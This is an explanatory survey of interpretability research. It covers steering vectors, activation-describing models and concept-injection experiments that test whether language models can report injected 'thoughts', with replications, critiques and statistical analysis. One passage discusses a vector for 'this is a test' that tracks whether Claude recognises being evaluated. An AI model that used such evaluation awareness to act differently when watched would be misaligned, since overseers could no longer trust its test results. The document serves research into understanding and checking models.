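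The researchers then applied the test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on one task, choosing between "is" and "are". The researchers had made this case deliberately hard by excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal before the method searched for an effective one. The problem therefore seems uncommon in ordinary use, although the test would miss many pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range.

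Methods that search for an effective direction are more exposed to this problem. When Liu and Chen trained such a search on models with the more visible kinds of hidden pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. This is a reason to be more careful with vectors trained to steer, such as those from ReFT-r1. Taking the difference between two averages at least doesn't involve searching for a direction that produces the desired answer.

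### Having another model describe the activation

Controls can show that a vector has a specific effect, but researchers still have to guess which explanations to test. They can get ideas by having another language model describe the activations in words.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one way of doing this. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and predicts the original activation. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ.

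An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in this form. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a model reading a text might be thinking about. Further training optimized only the accuracy of the reconstruction. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

These autoencoders learned from activations from ordinary text, so a bread vector on its own would be an unfamiliar input. A researcher can instead compare descriptions of the same activation with and without the vector added. If adding it leads to descriptions of meals in general, the vector probably means "food".

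Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such a comparison with a vector for "this is a test" in Claude Opus 4.6. More descriptions mentioned an evaluation when they added the vector, and fewer did when they subtracted it. This held on all six evaluations they tried, including some in which the model itself never mentioned being tested. They were checking the autoencoder and assumed the vector meant what its label said. The agreement supports both the autoencoder and the label, but it can't establish either independently.

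The researchers also used the autoencoder's descriptions to make new vectors. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the autoencoder described a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, reconstructed a vector from each version and injected the difference between the two. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. So the descriptions contained information that affected the model's output.

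The descriptions also include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that does not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but no such record exists for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

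In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. If the verbalizer writes "sandwich" for every activation about bread, and the reconstructor learns to turn "sandwich" back into those activations, the reconstruction is perfect even though the label is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which reduced accuracy only slightly. This makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but these tests wouldn't detect a consistently wrong label.

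Later work has tried to reduce the verbalizer's false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbalizer to narrow the range of activations that fit its description, instead of aiming at one reconstruction. This slowed the increase in false claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with several extensions, but found that longer training could make the descriptions less useful for some tasks.

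### Asking questions about a vector

An activation oracle is a language model trained across many tasks to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the term. The researcher adds an activation to the oracle's early activations, at a placeholder token in the prompt, and asks something like "What is the secret word?" The input can also be a difference between two activations or the direction of an autoencoder feature, so an oracle is better suited to a bread vector on its own.

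Training uses examples with known answers. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the work, describes three kinds of task: classifying texts, predicting the words before or after the token that produced the activation, and answering questions about a model that has hidden instructions, such as to act like a pirate. The oracles could also answer questions about models that had received further training and had not been used in training the oracles. In one test, they used the difference between a model's activations before and after further training to help identify what that training had changed.

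An oracle may infer something that the model under study never did. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine those facts and report "Irish" anyway. The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks "Is this vector about bread?", the oracle can give a plausible reply without using the vector. It is safer to ask an open question and repeat it with a random vector. If the oracle answers "bread" just as often with the random vector, its answer isn't evidence about the original one.

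Another problem is that an oracle may reconstruct the text that produced an activation and answer from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reconstructed texts almost word for word from the full set of activations in two models. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that correct answers about why a model had changed its mind mostly repeated nearby keywords. It also found that the oracle relied mainly on its own knowledge when asked about topics censored in Chinese models. But oracles could detect subtle steering before it affected the text, which is closer to what checking a vector requires.

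Attempts to fix these problems have had mixed results. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training to reduce invented and vague answers, but the oracles became only marginally more capable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) has one model describe the activation in text without seeing the question, and another answer from that text alone, so the question can't influence the description. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) asked oracles for a secret word and found that when they answered freely, agreement among twenty answers was the best-calibrated measure of confidence.

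Even an accurate description may not explain what a model does. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether changes to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them. The researchers therefore treat causal claims based on these descriptions as only suggestive, and recommend testing them by changing the prompt or the activations.

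## Asking a model whether a concept was injected

Injecting a bread vector can make a model write about loaves and ovens without any sign that it has detected something unusual. Lindsey tested whether a model can also report that a concept was injected. Ordinary conversation can't show whether a model has access to its inner states, because models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts and can write convincing descriptions either way. In an injection experiment, the researcher knows which concept was added to the activations and can check the model's report against it.

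### The prompt, the injection and the grading

Someone with backend access can repeat Lindsey's main experiment in these steps:

1. Make a concept vector for each of 50 words with the "Tell me about" template. Most of the 50 are concrete, such as "dust", "trumpets" and "milk", and a few are abstract, such as "peace" and "secrecy".
2. Open a conversation in which the user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind. The user adds that half the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and that the other half will be control trials, with no injection.
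3. Write "Ok." as the model's reply. The user then announces the first trial and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about.
4. Start adding the vector at the line break just before "Trial 1", and keep adding it at every later token, including those the model writes. The model has then read the explanation undisturbed.
5. Add the vector at a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model, at strength 2.
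6. Let the model write 100 tokens, choosing each at random according to its probabilities. Run 50 such trials with words drawn from the list, then run control trials.

Lindsey found this layer and strength by trying strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread evenly through each model, with 50 trials for every combination. In Claude Opus 4.1, strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Anyone running the experiment on another model has to do a new search.

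Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought and only then identify it correctly. If the injected concept was bread, a reply that denied any injection, mentioned bread and then reversed the denial failed, because the model could have read the word "bread" in its own answer. A reply that began with the word also failed, as did "Yes, I detect a bread", which treats bread as an object instead of a thought. But the grader's instructions accepted "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word, even though that isn't quite a claim that a thought was injected.

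### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey credits a model with introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria. The first is that the description is accurate.

A model's description of its internal state is grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it may only be repeating a phrase it learned in training.

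Internality means that a model's internal state influences its description of that state through processing inside the model, not through text the model has already written. If a model has written three sentences about bread, it can infer from them that it is thinking about bread, but any reader could make the same inference.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define precisely. The model has to represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely put the state into words. Lindsey gives the example of a model stimulated so that it tends to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, it begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The sentence is true, but the model did not need to recognise the thought before saying the word.

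The experiment tests accuracy directly, by comparing the word the model names with the injected one, and grounding, by comparing injection trials with control trials. It tests internality through the grading rule that the model must claim to notice a thought before it mentions the concept. Lindsey says that he does not demonstrate metacognitive representation. His evidence for it is indirect and comes from the form of the question. A bread vector pushes a model towards saying "bread", but there is no obvious reason why it would push the model towards saying that it detects an injected thought. For the vector to produce that claim, the model must register something about its own state, even if only that the state doesn't suit the conversation.

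Detection means reporting that something was injected, and identification means naming it correctly. Once the model has answered yes, the still-active vector could supply the word by ordinary steering, so Lindsey treats detection as the part that needs explaining. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeated the experiment on open models and found that they often detected an injection but could not reliably name it.

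### What the models reported

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 control trials, none of the production models falsely claimed to detect an injection. In one successful trial, Lindsey injected "constellations", and Opus 4.1 reported a sudden awareness of constellations, "specifically Orion and the Big Dipper". Researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and identified the basic concept. The model may have made up the rest of its report, including any account of how the thought felt.

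Most trials failed, and they failed in several ways:

- At low strengths, the model usually reported nothing. Some concepts also went unreported at strengths that were enough for others.
- Sometimes the model denied the injection in words that the injection had evidently influenced. With "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."
- At high strengths, the concept took over. With "vegetables", the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and with "dust" it described seeing a speck of dust. Stronger injections produced garbled text.
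- When Lindsey injected in later layers, the model sometimes noticed only after it had used the word. It denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

Lindsey also tested lists of 50 famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but had some success in every category.

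Random vectors were less effective than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 never reported an injection until the random vector was as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. These nine trials required only detection, because a random vector has no correct name, whereas the 20% for concept vectors also required the right word. Negatives of concept vectors, at strength 4, were about as effective as the concept vectors themselves. For both random vectors and negatives, the words the model named followed no pattern and included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made up these names, although it may have genuinely detected the injections.

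Lindsey tested whether the successes could be explained by injections making the model more inclined to say yes. The test used 20 unrelated questions to which the correct answer is no, half about the world ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and half about the model ("Do you get tired?"). The same injections did not increase the number of yes answers, unlike the strong first-layer injections of Hahami and colleagues.

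A subtler possibility is that the vector pushes the model to talk about bread, and that claiming to detect a thought about bread is the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the question to ask the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could now mention bread without claiming to detect it, but the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

Models also differed for reasons that have little to do with noticing injections. Lindsey tested "helpful-only" versions of several Claude models, trained to avoid refusing requests. Some often claimed to detect thoughts on control trials, where the helpful-only Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant". But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected real injections well above their false-positive rates, which suggests that the ordinary versions' reluctance to take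 part had hidden some ability. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, mostly had high false-positive rates, and none named injected concepts more often than it gave false positives.

### What such small counts support

A success rate of 20% in 50 trials means about 10 successes. If the model's true rate were 15% or 25%, a run of 50 trials could easily have given the same count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are compatible with a result. For an observed rate p in n trials, its limits are:

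[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.2, n = 50 and z = 1.96 (for a 95% interval), this comes to 0.221 ± 0.109, or roughly 11% to 33%. The experiment therefore shows that Opus 4.1 succeeds on a minority of trials, but the true rate could be one in eight or one in three. A second model that succeeded on 7 of 50 trials might be just as good.

A model that raises no false alarms in 100 control trials could still have a true false-positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it would be smaller.

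We can be much more certain that the two conditions differ than of the exact rate in either. If injection had no effect, and 10 of the 150 trials would have produced a correct report anyway, the chance of all 10 falling among the 50 injection trials would be about 1 in 100,000.

The 20% may well overestimate how often the same layer and strength would succeed on new trials, because it comes from the best of many combinations, and the interval doesn't account for that selection. If ten combinations all had a true success rate of 15%, the chance that at least one would reach 10 of 50 by luck would be about 90%, so the best score in a search tends to be too high. Lindsey then used the chosen layer and strength on his five further lists of concepts and again found some success in each, so luck in the search can't explain the whole effect. Researchers can avoid the overestimate by choosing the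 layer and strength on one set of words and measuring the success rate on another.

The interval also applies only to words like those on the list. Abstract nouns did better than other categories, so a list with more of them would probably have given a higher rate. Running more trials with words such as "milk" and "denim" would not reveal this.

### Separating a thought from the text on the page

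Lindsey's vectors come from activations recorded just after the model has read the word for a concept. An injection might therefore act like a hallucination, making the model process its input as if it contained a word such as "bread". His second experiment tested whether a model could distinguish the injected concept from the text it was reading.

He gave the model an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected a concept only at that sentence's tokens. In one version of the prompt, he asked which word the model thought about when it read the sentence, and in the other he asked it to repeat the sentence. He did this for 50 sentence-concept pairs.

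The model passed the repetition test if it reproduced the sentence exactly. It passed the thought test if a judge model, given its answer and a list of ten words, chose the injected word as the closest to the answer. A judge guessing at random would choose the injected word 10% of the time. A pair counted as a success only if the model passed both tests.

Every model did much better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was again about two thirds of the way through. At moderate strengths, the model could name the concept and still copy the sentence, so the injection had not simply replaced the text.

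This test is easier than the main one. The question already asks for a word, so if the injection makes a model more likely to say "bread", the model can answer correctly without detecting anything out of place. Lindsey doesn't find the result very surprising, since earlier work had shown that middle and late layers represent more than the words on the page. He takes it as proof that the ability exists, but not as a measure of how general it is, because the result depended on details of the prompt. For example, removing the words "Answer immediately" made the Opus models substantially worse.

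### Accepting a word the model didn't choose

In the third experiment, Lindsey again asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but he did not ask about injections. He used a prefill, which is text that the experimenter writes as the start of the model's answer, to supply an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

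Normally the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey reran the conversation and injected the bread vector at the tokens of the sentence before the supplied reply, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one case it then withdrew its reason as too strange.

To judge whether it meant to say a word, a model could reread the sentence and work out what it would probably have said, or it could use what it computed at the earlier tokens, which attention can still access. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the change in the model's answer must have come from the altered activations.

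Lindsey used 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a supplied word, and compared injecting the vector for that word, injecting the vector for a different word, and injecting nothing. The model disowned the word less often with the matching vector than in either other condition. Injecting the matching vector later, at the tokens of the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. So the concept had to be present before the supplied word, where an intention to say it would have been. The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and 4, and smaller in many other models.

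Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly under the same injection. This shows that the vector had not erased the text, but the injection could still have changed what the model associates with the sentence. If the clock sentence now suggested bread, the model could reasonably accept "bread" as a natural answer.

The best layer for this experiment was slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting at the layer that had worked best in the other two experiments had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms for these tasks and that "introspection" probably refers to several narrow abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has since studied the circuits behind the main experiment.

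### Holding a word in mind

In the fourth experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model can control what it represents, using the concept vectors to read activations rather than injecting them. He told the model to write a given sentence, and nothing else, while thinking about aquariums. At each token of the sentence, he measured the cosine between the model's activation and the "aquariums" vector. For comparison, he used the same prompt with "don't think about aquariums" and measured the cosine with the vectors for a set of unrelated words.

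All the models represented the word more strongly than the unrelated words when told to think about it, and less strongly when told not to. In most models, its representation stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to think about it. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction, and threatening punishment for it had a similar effect to an instruction not to think about them.

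Both instructions contain the word "aquariums", so its presence in the prompt can't explain the difference between them. Lindsey also tried sentences that contained the word without giving an instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". With these sentences, the difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent.

In Opus 4.1, the representation of the word faded to baseline by the last layer, so it had almost no influence on the text. In the Claude 3 models, it was still present in the last layer, more like a tendency to say the word. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness, because a model can follow an instruction to represent something without being able to report doing so.

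*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the same idea to newer models, using the Jacobian lens. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top reading was "orange" across a range of layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", so the model had done the calculation without writing any of it down.

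When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens readings less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than with no instruction, when it almost never appeared. The researchers compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear. Merely mentioning a concept could also make it appear in the readings almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so a study of this kind needs a condition that mentions the word neutrally.

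### When the experimenter supplies the "yes"

Small changes to the question can change what the main experiment tests. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without telling it that he might inject anything. Injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two replies gave any sign that the model had noticed the concept. Explaining the experiment evidently helped the model report the injection. The explanation can matter even more in other models. In *Latent Introspection*, adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised a Qwen 32B model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false positives. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) later tested a variant of Lindsey's prompt with a further control.

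The experimenter can also answer the detection question on the model's behalf. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers prefilled Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought, so the model only had to name it. Without an injection, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. When the researchers injected the word vector for another concept, such as "lightning", throughout the user's message, the model named that concept in most trials.

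The researchers injected nothing while the model was answering, so the vector was not directly affecting the word "lightning" as the model produced it. The word had not appeared earlier in the reply either. The injected concept affected the output at the point where the model had to name a thought. This is good evidence that the model could retrieve the concept from earlier tokens, but the prefill had already established that there was something to retrieve.

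In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) used the same kind of prompt on Mamba models. A Mamba model keeps a recurrent state instead of a transformer's stored keys and values. This state is a fixed-size summary that the model updates at every token. Researchers can therefore inject a concept into the residual stream or into the recurrent state.

Wang and Reid explained the experiment to the model and asked Lindsey's question. They then wrote the start of the model's answer, which began "Yes, I detect an injected thought", said that the thought was about the word, and stopped at an opening quotation mark, leaving the model to fill in the word. During the question, they added a word's vector to the model's activations, scaled at each layer they changed to eight times the normal length of that layer's activations. A trial succeeded if the injected word was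 the model's most likely next token.

With a concept injected into the recurrent state, Mamba-3 named the corresponding word in 49 of 101 trials, and Nemotron 3.5, an NVIDIA model that combines Mamba layers with attention, named it in 93 of 99. In the first trial, both models ranked "lightning" first. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in Mamba-3 and 25,338th in Nemotron. General disturbance can't explain such results, because it would not produce a different correct word each time.

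The same prompt gave very different results depending on where Wang and Reid injected the vector. With injections into the residual stream, Mamba-3 succeeded in 6 of 101 trials and Nemotron in none of 99. The older Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 did poorly even with injections into the recurrent state, succeeding in 0 and 4 of 99 trials respectively. Pythia 2.8B, a transformer, succeeded in 2 of 99. In their earlier study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Wang and Reid found no successes for the much larger Qwen3.6 27B, but Ouro, a small model that runs the same layers four times, put the injected word first in 31% of trials. Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model can name an injected word.

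The scores for Nemotron and Opus 4.1 look comparable, but they count different things:

| Test | What counted as success | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey's main prompt, Opus 4.1 | The model says it detects a thought, then names it | about 10 of 50 | 11–33% |
| Lindsey's prompt with a free choice of concept, Opus 4.1 | The same | 9 of 50 | 10–31% |
| Lindsey's "anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 | The reply suggests that the model noticed the concept | 2 of 50 | 1–13% |
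| Wang and Reid, Mamba-3 | The model names the word after a supplied "yes" | 49 of 101 | 39–58% |
| Wang and Reid, Nemotron 3.5 | The same | 93 of 99 | 87–97% |

Nemotron's 94% measures only how often it identified the injected concept. Because Wang and Reid wrote the "yes" themselves, the answer would have been "yes" on every control trial too, so the experiment has no meaningful false-positive rate. They state that their result does not establish spontaneous detection. Testing that in the same models would require removing the supplied words and comparing how likely each model is to answer "yes" with and without an injection.

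## Whether a correct report shows that the model looked inward

If researchers inject the concept of bread into Claude Opus 4.1 and the model reports a thought about bread, the report is correct, but the model may not have arrived at it by examining its own activations. Several groups have since proposed other ways an injection could lead to a correct report and tested them, mostly on open-weight models.

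### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B using the scores from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities. If d is the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO", and the model has to choose between these two answers, the probability of "YES" is 1/(1 + e^−d). This is 50% when d is 0 and falls quickly as d becomes negative.

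The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought at a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", then asked whether it had detected one. Without an injection, d was −3.96, so "YES" had a probability of about 2%. The strongest injection in the first layer raised d by 3.19 on average, which brings the probability to about 32%, so the model would still usually have answered "NO". But after the researchers corrected for its normal preference for "NO", its detection accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 50% by chance.

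They then repeated the injections with factual questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" This time d rose by 3.22. The two kinds of question moved together in every layer, as these averages over five strengths show:

| Layer of injection | Change in d, detection question | Change in d, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
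| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the change in the model's answers to the detection question and the change in its answers to unrelated questions had a correlation of 0.999. In this model, the apparent detection was entirely a shift that affected unrelated questions just as much, and in the later layers the shift was towards "NO".

Lindsey had checked for such a bias with 20 unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on LessWrong, counting answers can hide a shift in the scores. Suppose an injection raises d by 3 on every question. If the question is whether the Earth is flat, and the model is sure enough it isn't that d starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, and the model almost never says it. If d starts at −2 on the detection question,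 the same shift raises the probability of "yes" from 12% to 73%. A researcher who only counted answers would wrongly conclude that the injection hadn't biased the model toward "yes", and would take its yes on the detection question as a sign of detection.

The post's experiment injected vectors for 50 nouns into 14 open-weight models, at seven depths and five strengths. The result for each model was the change in d on the detection question minus the change on factual questions. The average was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16, but individual models differed greatly. In Qwen 1.7B the result was +4.14, so the injections multiplied the odds of "yes" about 60 times more on the detection question than on the factual ones. In Qwen 32B it was −2.83.

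An average of zero over such a mixed group doesn't show that no model detects injections, but the large negative results also weaken the case that some do. Introspection can't explain why injections would make a model relatively less inclined to report them, so something else must be able to move d by several points, and it might also explain the positive results.

The author's explanation is that an injection makes a model less sure of whatever it was going to answer, which pulls d towards 0 from either side. Questions such as "Is the Earth round?" can test this, because a general push towards "yes" would raise d and a loss of confidence would lower it. The averages for whole models followed no clear pattern, but across individual questions the starting value of d largely predicted the shift, with large positive and large negative values both moving towards 0. A factual question is therefore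 a fair control only if the model is about as sure of "no" on that question as on the detection question.

A loss of confidence alone can't raise "yes" above 50%, and some detection rates are about that high. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, reports that Qwen3 235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies when they injected at the best layer. They also used the logit lens on trials in which Qwen3 235B or Llama 3.1 405B had answered no. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, then dropped in the last layers. On simple factual questions, injections lowered the ratio.

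The logit lens can give poor readings in middle layers, but that should affect both kinds of question. A general push towards "yes" would also have raised the ratio for both. So the bias that explains the result in the 8B model doesn't seem to explain the results in these much larger models.

A bias towards "yes" on questions that resemble the detection question is harder to rule out. Lederman and Mahowald kept most of Lindsey's prompt but asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, injections produced as many "yes" answers to this question as to the original one, so a "yes" at those layers is not evidence that the model detected anything in itself.

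They therefore asked stranger questions at layers and strengths where the model seldom said yes to the question about the other model. At layer 30, with strength 6, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so the researchers conclude that some detection remains at these layers. This comparison is fairer than the one with the question about the other model, because they had not used the questions about hands and cows to choose the layers. Still, a sizeable share of the model's yes answers to the real question may have the same cause as its yes answers about the cow.

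### Finding the altered sentence

A bias towards "yes" can't help a model choose among ten possible answers. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which it was. They moved the injection through all ten positions without changing the sentences, so neither the content of a sentence nor a preference for a particular number could raise the score. With a moderate injection at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It was right in all 50 trials for some combinations of concept, layer and strength, such as "origami" in the first layer.

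In a second test, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. At layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7 and 73% for strengths 2 and 6, where chance is 50%. So this small model could compare the strengths of two injections into its own activations, even though it showed no sign of detecting an injection when asked a yes-or-no question.

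Both abilities depended on injecting the concept in an early layer. Accuracy at finding the sentence fell to chance or below for injections from layer 11 onwards, and accuracy at comparing strengths averaged 47% from layer 15 onwards. Lindsey's main experiment worked best with injections about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, so the two experiments may not measure the same ability.

The model also did not have to detect whether a thought had been injected, because the prompt stated that one sentence contained one. The researchers had written the start of the reply, up to the sentence number, so the model needed only to attend to whichever sentence stood out. When they injected at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer did so. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same machinery as it does for ordinary text, with no special circuit for introspection. Rubin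 and colleagues' results support this conclusion, since even in networks with random weights, a trace of the altered sentence reached later tokens. Unlike those networks, Llama could use the trace to answer a question, without anyone training a probe to read it.

### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and identification separately. They added 771 common nouns to Lindsey's 50 words, for 821 concepts in all, and injected each one at a range of layers and strengths. These are the results for their two models, with rates given as percentages of coherent replies:

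| Measure in Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection trials | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Model says it detects a thought (worst to best layer) | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Model also names the right concept (worst to best layer) | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. An actual false-positive rate of nearly 10% in Qwen, or nearly 6% in Llama, could still have produced no false alarms.

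The models named the right concept far more often than they would have by choosing at random among the 821 concepts. But Lederman and Mahowald attribute these successes to ordinary steering. If a model could partly perceive what had been injected, its wrong answers should be related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers (75%) were "apple", and the next most common, "dog", made up 6%.

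"Apple" is not a common word, making up about 0.003% of the words in a large collection of subtitles. It does seem to be a typical word for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when told to "Name a word". But on the detection prompt without an injection, the logit lens never showed "apple" above 0.014% at any layer, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the answer. Even with "apple" excluded, the wrong names tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. The models seem to have detected that something had happened and then filled in a likely word.

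Three further experiments tried to change identification without changing detection:

- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the concept's name, such as "Bread." At the layer where this helped identification in Qwen most, the rate of correct names rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the user's message, so that it was no longer active while Qwen answered. Detection hardly changed, but when they had injected at layer 50 or later, the model mentioned the concept much less often.
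- They counted how many words the model wrote before it named a concept. Wrong names came after about 12 words. Right ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35, as if the vector needed time to override "apple".

Another result from the second experiment fits the theory less well. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection early did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. When the injection stopped early, the vector could not have been pushing the model towards the word while it answered, so information about the concept must have reached the answer from earlier tokens.

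*Latent Introspection* gives more direct evidence that such information survives. The researchers also ended the injection before asking the question, then measured the mutual information between the concept they had injected and the one a Qwen 32B model picked out. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options. They found 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 bits when the model had first read the document about AI introspection. These scores are far from what reliable naming would produce, but a model that noticed only a disturbance, and not which concept caused it, would score close to 0.

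Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of the injection persist. They object that these effects could raise the probability of the right word directly, as steering does, without the model recognising that its activations had been changed. The measurement can't distinguish this from a case where the model does recognise the change.

*Introspection or entropy?* also tested this, by naming a concept in the question. If a model can tell what has been injected, then when asked about an injected thought of oceans, it should say yes more readily if the injected concept was "oceans" than if it was a distant one, such as "masquerades". The difference was not statistically significant in any of the 14 models. The author measured only the scores for "yes" and "no", so a vector that promotes the word "oceans" couldn't have produced a false success. This makes it one of the better tests of whether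 detection depends on content, and the result favours Lederman and Mahowald.

How often large open models succeed depends on the scoring. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* applied Lindsey's criteria for success and reached the conclusion in its title. Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model detected injections and named some of the concepts correctly. However, they excluded incoherent replies from their percentages and instructed their grader to be extremely lenient about which names counted as correct.

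### Two requirements for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, sets out two conditions an experiment must meet to show introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which means the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. Otherwise the model may only be predicting itself as an outsider would.

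Some experiments on self-knowledge fail this condition. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences labelled according to its own activations along some direction, and the model then predicted the labels of new sentences well. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that a simple classifier could predict such labels equally well from the first-layer representations of the words, before the model had processed them. When they instead defined the direction by training a probe on shuffled labels, so that it no longer matched any obvious property of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

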